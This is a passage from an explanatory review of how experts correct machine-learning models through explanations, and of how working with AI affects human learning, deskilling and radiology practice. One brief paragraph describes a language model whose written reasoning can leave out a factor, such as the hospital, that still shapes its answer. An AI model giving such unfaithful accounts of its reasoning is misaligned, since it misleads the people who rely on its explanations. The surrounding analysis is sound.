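Ross and colleagues leave the training images alone and change what training tries to minimise. Their loss, the total penalty that training tries to make small, has three terms:

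$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\, g_{nd}^2 \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers. For image *n*, *y* is 1 for the correct class *k* and 0 for the others, and *ŷ* is the probability the model gives each class. The penalty is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability.

The second term uses the expert's feedback. *A* is 1 if she marked pixel *d* of image *n* as irrelevant and 0 if she didn't. The gradient *g* measures how quickly the log probabilities, added up over all classes, change when that pixel changes slightly. A marked pixel with a gradient of 2 adds 4 to the sum, one with a gradient of 0.5 adds 0.25, and an unmarked pixel adds nothing. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by making the model less sensitive to the tag.

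The third term discourages large values of the model's internal numbers, *θ*, a common way to stop a model from fitting quirks of its training data. The two *λ*s control how much the second and third terms count. In most experiments, the researchers set *λ*₁ to 1,000, which made the penalties for wrong answers and wrong reasons similar in size.

The method penalises sensitivity to irrelevant pixels instead of rewarding sensitivity to relevant ones. This is because a small change to a relevant pixel should make little difference when the model is confident, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient for that pixel should be. The penalty is soft, so the model can still use a pixel marked as irrelevant if doing so improves its answers enough. This gives some protection if the expert marks a slightly wrong area.

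Unlike counterexamples, the penalty doesn't require anyone to decide how to erase a tag realistically. But it works only for models whose gradients the software can calculate, such as neural networks. It also controls only the effect of small changes to the input, and removing a tag is a large change.

Ross and colleagues tested their approach on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The square's shade revealed the digit during training but was random in the test. Their network got 96% of ordinary test digits right, but only 55% when the squares were present. They report that both LIME and gradients exposed the problem, and that the penalty overcame it.

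### Healthcare workers who change the training data

Experts can also correct the data. In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) gave 70 healthcare workers 15 minutes to improve a model that predicted diabetes. The workers, most of them under 30, included nurses, paramedics and trainees. They read the explanations and then, rather than marking them as wrong, removed variables, excluded patients with extreme values, or chose from a list of data problems for the program to repair.

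In the experiment, one group saw explanations of the model, such as SHAP charts and decision rules. Another saw explanations of the training data, including its distributions and quality problems. A third saw both. Because every group saw explanations, the experiment can compare the three displays but can't show whether explanations were better than none.

Of the people who saw both kinds, 88.8% raised the model's accuracy, compared with about 59% of those who saw only the data and 40% of those who saw only the model. (The last two percentages fit the reported group sizes, 25 and 27, only if the sizes were swapped.) The group that saw both ended with significantly higher accuracy than either other group. They also found the task more demanding, but their trust in the system and understanding of it did not differ significantly.

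Interviews with another 30 healthcare workers suggest why explanations of the model weren't enough. Nurses already had views about how important glucose or insulin was, and a chart that ranked the variables gave them nothing to fix. The data display showed suspiciously many zeros among the patients' measurements. One participant realised that the problem might be in the system rather than the patients, and an expert can act on that kind of problem.

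The accuracy gains are less certain than they look. Bhattacharya and colleagues showed participants the model's test accuracy after each change and asked them to finish with their most accurate version. Someone who tries many versions will sometimes get a higher score by luck. An accuracy target can also encourage people to keep a shortcut the model relies on. For example, if every test image came from the same hospital, a nurse who removed a hospital tag from the data might see accuracy fall and put the tag back.

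Participants in all three groups succeeded more often when they made changes themselves than when they used automatic repairs. In the group that saw both explanations, 75% of manual attempts raised accuracy, compared with 59% of automated ones. In *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025) compared the two approaches in a study of 74 healthcare experts. They report that direct control over the training data significantly improved the model while maintaining trust and understanding, but they still recommend combining the approaches.

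### When the expert is wrong

People make mistakes when they correct explanations, and a mistake can affect more than one case. In the Enron experiment, the students' choice of folder matched the original owner's only 64.2% of the time. The students were sorting strangers' emails into overlapping folders, so a radiologist marking X-rays should make fewer mistakes, though she will still make some.

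CAIPI can multiply an expert's error because it makes several counterexamples from each part of an image she marks as irrelevant. If she wrongly marks three parts and the program makes five counterexamples for each, it adds 15 misleading images. For example, she might mistake a faint cloudy patch for a shadow and mark it as irrelevant when it is actually the pneumonia. The program changes the patch but keeps the label, so the model learns from images labeled "pneumonia" that no longer contain its visible sign.

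Teso and Kersting suggest giving counterexamples less weight when the feedback may be unreliable. The soft penalty from Ross and colleagues serves a similar purpose. In *EXMOS*, some of the interviewed healthcare workers wanted colleagues to approve changes first, and 60% of those who had seen only explanations of the model worried that incorrect changes would lead to poor predictions. This review takes more of the experts' time, but it seems worthwhile for a correction that will affect every future patient.

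An undo button also helps, but only with mistakes that people can notice. The students were more likely to undo a change when it moved many emails to the wrong folders. A radiologist won't see such a visible effect if her correction makes the model miss faint pneumonia, so someone has to test the model on those cases.

Experts can also give feedback about the right reasons, for example by outlining the lung, but this may be less effective. In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022), Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues compared six ways to train on explanation feedback. HINT, the only one that rewarded attention to the right area, did not improve accuracy on clothing images with misleading squares. A model rewarded for using the lung can still use the tag. Friedrich and colleagues also think people usually find it easier to identify a wrong reason than to specify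 the right one.

### When the explanation improves but the shortcut remains

Training a model against an explanation can improve the explanation more than the model. Friedrich and colleagues checked for this by examining the same corrected models with several explanation methods, including GradCAM, which produces heat maps from a network's internal activity. Schramowski and colleagues (2020) had used these heat maps in their version of the penalty on wrong reasons.

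The results below are for the clothing images. The last three columns show how much each explanation method focused on the misleading square, so lower scores are better.

| Correction | Test accuracy | Gradients | GradCAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 25.0 | 34.8 | 57.6 |
| Penalty on gradients | 89.4% | 0.0 | 24.2 | 27.4 |
| Penalty on GradCAM | 78.6% | 2.1 | 4.6 | 38.1 |
| Counterexamples | 87.7% | 8.1 | 24.4 | 31.1 |

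The gradient penalty reduced the gradient score to zero, but LIME still put considerable weight on the square. A team that checked the model only with the explanation method it had used in training would think it had removed the shortcut completely.

But the shortcut may not have survived, despite LIME's score. The corrected model got 89.4% of the test images right, about the same as a model trained without any misleading squares (89.1%). The squares' shades were random in the test, so a model that relied heavily on them would have made many more mistakes. The penalty on GradCAM is more concerning because it made GradCAM's heat maps look much better but recovered only about two thirds of the lost accuracy.

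The results for ISIC19, a set of skin photographs, are harder to interpret. The penalty on GradCAM reduced the GradCAM score from 35.2 to 0.9, while test accuracy stayed at 88.4%. No version of these photographs without the misleading feature was available for comparison. If the same shortcut works in the test images, a model that stops relying on it may be no more accurate, and accuracy alone can't show whether the model still uses it.

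The best way to test whether a model relies on a tag in X-rays is still to add or remove the tag on X-rays kept out of training and count how many diagnoses change. But someone has to notice the tag first, and Teso and Kersting's method, CAIPI, asks people to correct only the parts that the explanation highlights. LIME, which produces these explanations, can give different ones for the same prediction, so Teso and Kersting ran it ten times and kept the parts that appeared most often.

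Feedback on a language model's written reasons carries the same risk. If a doctor objects that a model's reasoning mentions the hospital, the model may produce new reasoning that leaves the hospital out. The hospital could still affect the answer, like the unacknowledged hints in Young's experiments. To check, the doctor could change the hospital's name in the question and see whether the diagnosis changes.

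### What the feedback costs

Marking part of an image takes longer than confirming a label, and some of the successful experiments relied on a great deal of marking. Teso and Kersting's clothing experiment used corrections for every training image in a dataset of 70,000, which is more than a radiologist could make by hand.

Fewer corrections can be enough if training uses them well. On the coloured-pixel images, Ross and colleagues needed to mark about 1,000 images, or 5% of the dataset, to switch their network from the corner rule to the other rule. When they included marked images in every small training batch, 50 were enough. A person could mark 50 of these images in an afternoon, although marking the corners of a 25-pixel image is much easier than marking an X-ray.

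Some shortcuts need only one correction. If the hospital tag is always in the same corner, an expert can point it out and an engineer can crop that corner from every image. Cropping takes less work than a penalty and is more certain to remove the shortcut. The explanation is still useful because it helps someone find the tag. Counterexamples and penalties are more valuable when a shortcut appears in different places, overlaps with the lung, or is irrelevant in some images but important in others.

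Ross and colleagues also offer a method for when nobody knows which features to mark. It trains a model, finds the inputs that the model used most, trains a second model with a penalty for using those inputs, and then repeats the process. On the coloured-pixel images, the first model used one rule, the second used the other, and the third did no better than guessing because there were no rules left. An expert can then compare a few models and choose the one with the best reasons, which may take much less time than marking hundreds of images. But she has to understand the reasons, and the right one may not be among them.

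Experts' time is also easy to waste early in training. Teso and Kersting warn that a model's first explanations can be arbitrarily bad and may confuse people, so they suggest waiting until the model has learned a little before showing any.

### What giving feedback does to people

Honeycutt and colleagues reported in 2020 that asking people for feedback can lower their trust in a model. This may be because people pay more attention to errors when they are looking for them. Lower trust is appropriate if the errors are real and still there, but it is a problem if the model has improved and people still judge it by how it used to behave.

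Seeing explanations change over time can help people judge whether a model has learned the correct rule. Teso and Kersting had 17 students watch simulated sessions in which a model learned to classify tiny images. The predictions were identical in every session. Without explanations, 35% of the students believed the model had learned the correct rule. That share rose to 65% when the explanations gradually came to show that rule, and fell to 12% when they didn't. The sample was small, and the students watched someone else give feedback.

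People who could edit EluciDebug's explanations rated the program as more helpful than people who could only label messages (4.8 compared with 4.3 out of 6), and there was no evidence that they found the work harder. This result is more encouraging than Honeycutt and colleagues' finding but doesn't contradict it, because both groups gave feedback and the experiment therefore can't show whether giving feedback raised or lowered trust.

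How the system responds to corrections also seems to matter. In the Enron experiment, 16 of the 43 students complained that the program learned too little from them, and 12 complained that it changed too much. The program marked in red every email that had moved, and a single edit could produce what the researchers called a "wall of red". EluciDebug handled this better by showing small changes, such as a 9% rise in confidence, next to the messages they affected.

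A radiologist usually gets no such response, because engineers may not retrain the model until months after she marks a tag. The hospital could at least show her how many diagnoses changed when the engineers covered the tag, before and after they retrained the model with her correction.

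## What people learn from working with a model

A radiologist who spends a year correcting a model may change as well. She could "learn from the model" in any of three ways:

- She makes better diagnoses while the model is helping her.
- She makes better diagnoses after the hospital takes the model away.
- She gets better at knowing when the model is wrong.

Experiments on advice usually test people only while they have the advice, so they measure how well people perform with it but not what they learn from it. Suppose a radiologist is right 75% of the time alone and 85% of the time with a model. If the hospital switches the model off after a year, she might be right 80% of the time because she has learned to spot the features it detects. She might also be back at 75%, or down to 70% because she has stopped searching the images carefully. Her 85% accuracy with the model is consistent with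 all three cases, since it combines her knowledge with the model's. To tell them apart, researchers have to test her without the model on new X-rays and compare her with radiologists who spent the year working without one, because people learn something from a year of practice anyway.

The second and third outcomes can also occur without each other. An engineer might learn that a model fails on X-rays from portable machines and still be unable to read a lung X-ray. A student might learn a lot about pneumonia from a model that is nearly always right, but not know when it fails because she has never seen it fail.

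### Which meal has more fat?

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, measured the first two outcomes separately. They studied incidental learning, a by-product of doing something else. For example, a doctor who asks a colleague about one patient may pick up a fact that helps with the next.

Participants chose which of two meals had more fat, protein, carbohydrate or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. Each of the eight facts came up three times, with different meals. People answered the first question alone, the second with some kind of help, and the third alone again, which showed whether they had learned the fact.

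The researchers scored improvement as a share of the possible improvement, so going from 50% to 75% right counts as 0.5. In every experiment, they compared the simulated model's help with simply telling people afterwards whether they were right.

| Help from the model | People | Gain with help | Gain afterwards | Gain afterwards if told only right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and fact | 251 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
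| Own answer first, then recommendation and fact | 268 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Fact without a recommendation | 221 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three kinds of help improved people's answers while they had it, but only a fact without a recommendation taught them more than feedback on whether their answers were right or wrong. A repeat of that experiment with 300 people gave the same result.

People who saw a recommendation could follow it without reading the fact beside it, but those who saw only the fact, "avocados are a significant source of fat", had to find the avocado and work out the answer themselves. Gajos and Mamykina think this extra work produced the learning. They took the idea from an experiment on navigation aids, in which people found their way equally well with or without arrows showing where to turn, but learned more about the route without them.

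The result in the middle row surprised the researchers. Asking people for their own answer first had reduced over-reliance in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, so it seemed likely to make people think about the explanation too. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that asking first may instead make people think harder about what they already know. That would help them resist bad advice without teaching them anything new.

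A recommendation doesn't always prevent learning. Gajos and Mamykina mention a chess experiment in which people learned from recommended moves that came with carefully written explanations, though chess players are usually thinking hard already. People also learned well from the facts about food when they saw them after answering, along with feedback on whether they were right. Their gains were between 0.32 and 0.35, about the same as with the fact alone.

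These results have several limits. The simulated model was always right, so participants couldn't learn when it fails, and the experiments didn't test false explanations. The participants were laypeople making choices with no consequences, and the researchers tested them within minutes. People who enjoy effortful thinking learned more from the fact alone than others did (0.39 compared with 0.26). No single experiment compared the fact alone with the fact plus a recommendation, so the difference between them comes from separate comparisons with the same baseline.

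The explanations were also unusually good for teaching because they were facts about food. A heat map describes only the model, so a radiologist who saw one without the pneumonia flag would have to do more of the diagnosis but might still learn little about pneumonia.

### When a model disagrees with a physician

Physicians can also learn from a model when it makes them reconsider their own reasoning. Researchers studied this "machine-induced reflection" in physicians who diagnosed X-rays with a machine-learning system. They analysed the physicians' performance, survey answers and verbal protocols (records of what people say as they think aloud).

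Physicians thought more critically and reflected more deeply when they saw a conflict between their view and the system's than when they saw agreement. For example, a physician who thinks the lungs are clear and then sees that the system reports pneumonia has a reason to look at the image again and check whether she missed something. If the system also reports clear lungs, she will probably move on to the next patient.

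Physicians are therefore least likely to reflect on the mistakes they share with the system. Similarly, the quiz players in Gor and colleagues' tournament usually kept a wrong answer when an AI teammate had repeated it. A hospital could address this by sending confirmed diagnoses back to radiologists, including for cases where everyone agreed.

People can reflect on a case without learning from it. In a small study of lung specialists, some contradictions with a model led them to reconsider their first diagnosis, and by the end their diagnoses overlapped more with the model's. The specialists may have learned from the model, or they may simply have given in to it. Distinguishing the two would require correct diagnoses for comparison and a later test on new X-rays.

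Experience should affect how physicians respond to a system's answer, but the effect could go in either direction. A novice may not have a view of her own that the answer could conflict with, so she may use it to fill the gap. An experienced physician will notice when the answer conflicts with her view, but may attribute the conflict to a machine error. Jussupow and colleagues studied both groups, but included too few experienced physicians to show how much experience itself contributes.

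Few designs try to teach people when a model fails. One diagnostic system showed users two earlier cases that had received the same advice as the current one, which had been right in one case and wrong in the other. This is a sensible way to teach caution, because it makes people look for what separates the two. More experienced users valued the system highly, but it didn't significantly improve diagnostic accuracy.

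### Fusion and reciprocal learning

In the arrangements described so far, any learning by the person was a side effect. Reciprocal human-machine learning organises work so that the person and the model keep learning from each other. Te'eni, Zagalsky and colleagues (2023), in *Reciprocal Human-Machine Learning*, developed the theory from research on how people learn from one another, then built a system called Fusion to put it into practice.

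In *The Design of Reciprocal Learning between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Zagalsky, Te'Eni and colleagues (2021) describe Fusion, a system that classifies text messages. They developed it with experts who study two kinds of cybersecurity forum, one concerned with drug trafficking and the other with hacker attacks. They explain that the work needs both experts and a model because experts can't read messages as fast as they arrive, and a model often lacks the context to interpret them.

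One cycle runs roughly as follows:

1. The expert and the model work on classifying a set of messages.
2. They exchange feedback about the classifications.
3. The model updates what it has learned, and the expert revises her own idea of what belongs in each category.
4. They bring these revised ideas to the next cycle.

Suppose an analyst is separating plans for attacks from idle talk. She passes over a post, but the model flags it because it names software that also appears in earlier plans. She looks up the software and starts to watch for it. She also tells the model that another post it flagged was a joke. In the next cycle, the model is less likely to flag such jokes, and she is less likely to miss such plans. Ordinary interactive machine learning is designed only for the model to learn from the person.

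*A hybrid mixed methods design of qualitative enhancement and reciprocal feedback loop* (Silverman, Te'eni and colleagues) adds a stage in which people study the material qualitatively before the automated classification and reciprocal feedback begin. This seems useful because experts can teach a model little if their own categories are vague.

Zagalsky and colleagues report that experts clearly improved the model's classifications over time, and that both expert and model developed their knowledge of how to classify messages. Te'eni and colleagues then ran two experiments that tracked learning by people and by the model over eight cycles. Researchers can measure the model's progress by counting its errors, but an expert's understanding of what makes a post threatening is harder to record. Zagalsky and colleagues say that capturing the knowledge the expert and model gain jointly remains a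 challenge.

Continuing to teach the expert matters most when the subject keeps changing. If forum members adopt new slang, an expert who stopped learning last year can't tell that the model is out of date. *What it takes to control AI by design* (2026) therefore proposes two modes of work. In the stable mode, the system classifies messages under human oversight, and in the adaptive mode, people and the model learn from each other again.

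Most of this evidence comes from the people who designed Fusion. Te'eni also co-wrote *Human–AI Enhancement of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Cohen, Te'eni and colleagues), which applies the approach to detecting cyber threats, and Bar-Ilan University's publication list includes a paper in which the group applies it to terrorist influencers. These papers show that the designers can use the method on several problems, but they don't independently confirm that it works, because designers know how to get the best from their own system and can choose tasks that suit it.

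An outside team would need to compare Fusion's users with experts who sort the same messages without the model's feedback, and then test both groups alone on new messages, because people who sort messages for eight cycles will improve through practice. The team would also need correct labels from someone outside the loop, because an expert and a model that keep exchanging feedback will tend to agree more, even if they are converging on a mistake.

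A separate group tested a related idea using active learning, in which the system sends selected parts of the model's knowledge back to the people who label its data. The group reports benefits from this feedback, which gives the general idea some independent support, though the group didn't test Fusion.

### More accurate and more alike

A model's advice can also make people worse as a group, even when each person improves. Researchers used a mathematical model, experiments and a simulation to study how advice affects unique human knowledge, which is knowledge that people have and the model lacks. People who received a model's advice became more accurate individually, but their answers became more alike and their unique knowledge shrank.

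This can hurt a group, such as three radiologists who each diagnose the same six patients for a hospital that goes with the majority diagnosis.

| | Patients diagnosed wrongly | Number right |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist A, alone | 1 and 2 | 4 |
| Radiologist B, alone | 3 and 4 | 4 |
| Radiologist C, alone | 5 and 6 | 4 |
| Majority of the three | None | 6 |
| Each radiologist, following the model | 6 | 5 |
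| Majority, all following the model | 6 | 5 |

Working alone, each radiologist makes two mistakes, and the other two outvote her both times. The model makes only one mistake, so each radiologist does better by following it. But then all three make the same mistake about patient 6, and a vote can no longer correct it. Radiologists A and B had knowledge about that patient that the model lacked, and the group lost that knowledge when they followed the model.

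The example is tidy because the radiologists never make the same mistake when they work alone. If each is right with probability *r* and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$r^3 + 3r^2(1-r)$$

The first term covers cases where all three are right, and the second covers cases where exactly two are. With *r* at 70%, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If all three instead follow a model that is right 75% of the time, each person's accuracy rises by five points, but the majority's accuracy falls by 3.4 points.

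A model that is right 85% of the time would reverse this, because it is more accurate than the three radiologists and they should follow it. But nine independent people who are each right 70% of the time reach about 90% by majority vote, so copying the same model would make them less accurate. Real radiologists share training and find the same images difficult, so their mistakes are never fully independent and voting helps them less than in this example.

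In the researchers' simulation, which used data from their experiments, groups advised by AI were far less effective than groups without it. The researchers found that remedies such as personalising the advice to each person worked well for both individuals and groups.

The loss of knowledge may not be permanent. A radiologist who accepts the model's wrong answer for patient 6 might still have diagnosed that patient correctly on her own. Her answer shows that she didn't use what she knew, and the patient is misdiagnosed whether or not she has forgotten it. Only a later test without the model would show whether she has.

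Knowledge that only people have is valuable because the model can't supply it. *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) describes an experiment in which people estimated house prices with a model. The model had only a table of data, while the people could also see a photograph. The photograph increased both how much people could add to the model's predictions and how much they did add. If they had learned to copy the model, they would not have used what they saw in the photograph.

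A hospital can protect this knowledge by collecting people's judgments before they see the model's. Science of Intelligence's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a simulation that combined diagnoses from medical professionals and five AI models on more than 2,100 written cases. The mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only people or only models. In another procedure, one person and the model answer separately, and a second person joins if they disagree. This was more accurate than giving people the model's advice in every dataset where researchers compared the two approaches. These procedures keep mistakes from spreading, but people learn from them only if they later find out how the cases turned out.

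### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

Deskilling means losing an ability through lack of use, in this case because a machine does part of the work. The most direct evidence that this may happen to professionals comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology) examines four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool at the end of 2021 to mark possible polyps on the screen during the examination. The centres were in a trial that switched the tool on or off by date, so endoscopists still did some examinations without it.

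The researchers compared examinations done without AI in about the three months before the tool arrived with those done in the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of six points with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5. All 19 endoscopists were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, and only four had a higher rate afterwards.

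In the study, detection without AI was lower after the tool arrived, and differences in patients' age and sex don't explain the fall. The study can't establish that the tool caused it, because the trial randomised whether an examination used AI, not whether it took place before or after AI arrived, and it had no comparison group of centres that never had the tool.

Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. Endoscopists might find fewer adenomas per examination when they are busier, and patients from a waiting list might have fewer adenomas. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), likewise warned against concluding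 that AI alone was responsible.

The examinations that did use AI add to this doubt. Endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of these patients, compared with 22.4% of patients examined without AI in the same months and 28.4% before the tool was introduced. In an earlier trial, the same tool had raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken 28.4% to roughly 34%. So something seems to have lowered detection both with and without AI. The endoscopists may have been searching less well, but a change in patients or workload would produce the same pattern.

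Even if the tool did cause the fall, the endoscopists may have lost attention rather than knowledge. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that regular use of the tool made the endoscopists less motivated and focused when they worked without it. They cite an experiment in which people moved their eyes less during colonoscopy with AI, and another in which physicians detected less on mammograms when they expected AI support. Attention should be easier to recover than knowledge, but the study didn't follow the endoscopists long enough to see whether their detection improved again. The number of advanced adenomas they found per examination hardly changed, though these were rare enough that the study could have missed a difference.

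If the fall is real, trials that test doctors with and without a tool they already use could overstate its benefit. The apparent advantage of AI here, 25.3% against 22.4%, might exist only because the endoscopists had become used to AI and did worse without it.

### What separates teaching from erosion

The clearest difference is that the people who learned about food had to reach the answer themselves, while a polyp detector marks the spot before the endoscopist has finished looking. Feedback also matters, since people learned just as much when they answered first and then found out whether they were right and why. In most hospitals, a radiologist who accepts a flag doesn't find out whether that was right or why.

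Regular practice without the model may not be enough to preserve skill. After the tool arrived, endoscopists still did almost half of the Polish examinations without it, yet detection in those examinations fell. If AI caused the decline, this much unaided practice did not prevent it. A hospital that plans "AI-free days" would be wise to measure performance on those days rather than assume they preserve skill.

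Trainees face a different risk. *AI as Teammate* (2026), an article on medical training, cites work on "never-skilling", the concern that students who always have AI may never acquire a skill. A before-and-after study like the Polish one can't detect this, because these students have no earlier performance to decline from. Researchers would have to compare them with students who trained without AI.

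Randomised experiments have compared ways of presenting explanations to laypeople and tested the participants a few minutes later. Bauer and colleagues' investment game tested people after the help had ended. Researchers have also tested how advice affects the variety of people's answers. The colonoscopy study could not evaluate explanations because its tool gave none and only marked a place on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that explainable AI and cognitive forcing might protect against deskilling, but no study has yet tested whether either does.

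They call for randomised crossover trials, in which each endoscopist would work for a period with AI and a period without it, in random order. This would separate the tool's effect from changes in patients or workload, but skill lost in the first period could carry over into the second. Assigning whole hospitals to different arrangements would avoid that problem. At some hospitals, radiologists could see the model's recommendation with its explanation. At others, they could read the X-ray themselves first, then see only the explanation, followed by the confirmed diagnosis. The rest could use no model. After a year, radiologists from all the hospitals would read the same new X-rays alone, then judge a set of the model's outputs that included known mistakes.

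## How explanations work inside organisations

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers knew the correct answer, and participants didn't have to defend theirs to anyone. A radiologist at work may have three minutes for an image and never learn whether she was right. She signs a report that another doctor will act on, and she has the professional authority to ignore the tool. Researchers have studied these conditions mostly by watching and interviewing people at work, which shows how they use a tool but rarely how accurate they are with it.

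### Three radiology departments

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) is a study of 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital, which the paper calls Urbanside. Over ten months, the researchers observed them making over 1,000 diagnoses in three departments, each with its own AI tool. One tool circled possible nodules (small growths that may be cancer) on lung CT scans. Another marked suspicious areas on mammograms. The third estimated a child's bone age from a hand X-ray, which helps doctors decide whether to treat delayed growth.

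None of the tools gave reasons for its results. Radiologists formed their own judgment before they looked at the tool's result, and in all three departments the two differed in most cases.

| | Lung nodules | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | CT scan in many thin slices | Eight views of the breasts | One X-ray and a textbook of standard images |
| Workload | High | Over 100 patients a day, under three minutes each | Seven or eight a day, among 40 to 50 other diagnoses |
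| Usual response to disagreement | Investigated the tool's result and often changed their own | Glanced at the marked area and dismissed it | Looked at the same images again and kept their answer |

When the lung tool circled a spot that a radiologist hadn't noticed, she zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and compared earlier scans. A blood vessel continues from slice to slice, while a nodule ends abruptly. She could therefore find out what was inside the circle without knowing why the tool had drawn it. One radiologist who saw three unexpected circles rejected one and added the other two to his findings.

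Lebovitz and colleagues call these habits "AI interrogation practices", meaning the ways people relate the tool's claim to their own. These practices fit Fok and Weld's argument that people need to verify an answer more than they need to understand how a model reached it.

The breast radiologists had less time, and after years of false marks they expected little. "It's not worth my time to evaluate it", one said. The researchers couldn't tell whether ignoring the tool helped or harmed patients, because the hospital lacked full information about what happened to them later.

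Bone age was the easiest of the three judgments, but the tool made radiologists less sure of it. The textbook's standard images are a year apart, while the tool gave answers such as 11 years and 8 months. One radiologist admitted she would have no answer if someone asked how she knew that. A doctor who has to justify a number to a colleague has a reason to leave it out of her report, even if it is accurate.

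An explanation might have helped here. The pediatric radiologists wondered whether the tool was using the wrist bones. If it was, they might have disagreed with it. Software that could highlight the relevant parts of the X-ray existed for this algorithm, but the hospital hadn't installed it.

The researchers describe the chest radiologists' approach as "engaged augmentation". Augmentation usually means that a person does better with a model than alone, which the study didn't measure. It found that these radiologists took the tool's results into account and felt more certain afterwards. The tools also took up time in every department, although vendors tend to sell them as a way to save time.

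### When the correct answer is an opinion

A leader of AI research at Urbanside thought explanations were unnecessary as long as users could see that a tool performed well. Whether this is right depends on how the hospital knows that the tool performs well.

*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) reports how 23 managers at the same hospital, most of them practising radiologists, evaluated five tools. The managers began with each tool's published AUC, a score that is 1 when a model ranks every diseased case above every healthy one and about 0.5 when it ranks them at random. Developers calculate this score by comparing a tool's outputs with "ground truth", the labels they treat as correct. For many of these tools, those labels were other radiologists' opinions.

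All five tools had high published scores but disappointed the managers when the hospital tried them. One manager complained that the tool meant to outline brain tumours included half the scalp.

Some mistakes would be obvious to anyone, but others were harder to judge. When a hospital piloted a tool that estimates bone age, it used the average of two senior radiologists' answers as the ground truth. Radiologists use different textbooks and methods to estimate bone age, and the same radiologist may give a different answer on another day. The managers wondered whether the tool was inaccurate or had learned another hospital's standards. No further test could settle this, because there is no absolute measure of bone age.

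Suppose a model matches the experts' labels for 95 of 100 patients, so its developer reports 95% accuracy, but the labels themselves are right for 85. If each patient either has the disease or doesn't, the model could be right for anywhere from 80 to 90 patients, depending on how many of the five labels it disagrees with are wrong.

Labels also leave out most of what experts do. Lebovitz and colleagues distinguish "know-what", the answers that experts write down, from "know-how", the practical skill they use to reach and check those answers. A radiologist who is unsure about a mammogram can order an ultrasound, look up the patient's history or recommend a biopsy. The mammogram tool received only one mammogram and had learned from labels that recorded only conclusions.

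An explanation is limited by the information the system receives. A heat map might show exactly which parts of a mammogram influenced the tool's result, but it can't highlight an ultrasound that the tool never received. Disputed labels also make it hard to measure appropriate reliance, because counting how often people reject wrong advice requires knowing which advice was wrong.

### Auditing and altering

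Hiring has a similar problem, because a company never sees how the candidates it rejected would have performed. *When the Machine Meets the Expert* (van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2021) followed developers building a hiring system for a large international organisation. The developers wanted to identify suitable candidates from the data, without involving hiring experts. But working with the system made both groups reconsider how they judged candidates, and the developers alternated between excluding and including the experts' knowledge. They ended up with a hiring process that combined the model with expert judgment.

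Some of this work continues after a system is in use. In *Augmenting the Algorithm*, Grønsund and Aanestad (2020) spent two years studying a company in international maritime trade that had introduced an algorithm for analysis and prediction. People at the company took on new work around the algorithm. They audited it by establishing correct answers themselves and comparing its output with them. They also did what the researchers call altering, continually improving the algorithm and the way the company collected its data.

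An auditor can tell that an output is wrong by comparing it with the right answer, without any explanation. Whoever has to change the algorithm also needs to know what caused the error, and an explanation can suggest where to look.

Urbanside's radiologists could audit their tools to some extent but couldn't change them. American regulators approved a fixed version of each tool, and a vendor needed new approval to update it.

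### Tax debts, sepsis and safety documents

Organisations have more options when they help to build the model. Rinta-Kahila, Asadi Someh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability*, studied three such projects:

- An Australian state revenue agency wanted to identify landowners who were likely to fall behind on their land tax. Its model learned from about 200 million records covering nearly 100,000 taxpayers.
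- An Australian state health department piloted a model that looked for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in patients waiting for emergency treatment.
- An American conglomerate used a model to check contractors' written safety policies. About 80,000 new contractors a year had to pass this check.

The researchers started from a framework by Kayande and colleagues (2009), which compares a model, its user's beliefs and reality. Any two of these can disagree. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues split the users into data scientists, who build the model, and domain experts. That leaves four things to compare and six possible gaps:

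| Gap between | Example from the projects |
|---|---|
| Data scientists and domain experts | The two groups needed a business architect or clinical director to translate between them |
| Data scientists and reality | Developers didn't know whether three late payments were a serious warning |
| Domain experts and the model | Tax staff had to learn that a 90% risk is not a certainty |
| Data scientists and the model | Developers couldn't fully follow their own neural network |
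| Domain experts and reality | Hospital staff treated a pulse above 120 as a sign of sepsis but not a pulse of 119 |
| The model and reality | A model that is easy to explain may predict less accurately |

The study identifies three mechanisms that narrowed these gaps. The first, developing a shared understanding, relied mostly on people explaining things to each other. A tax collection team leader took the developers through each step from the first notice to legal action. The developers then explained to tax staff how the model used their records and why nobody should send letters automatically based on its predictions. Their explanation also showed the staff why they needed to record their conversations with taxpayers in more detail.

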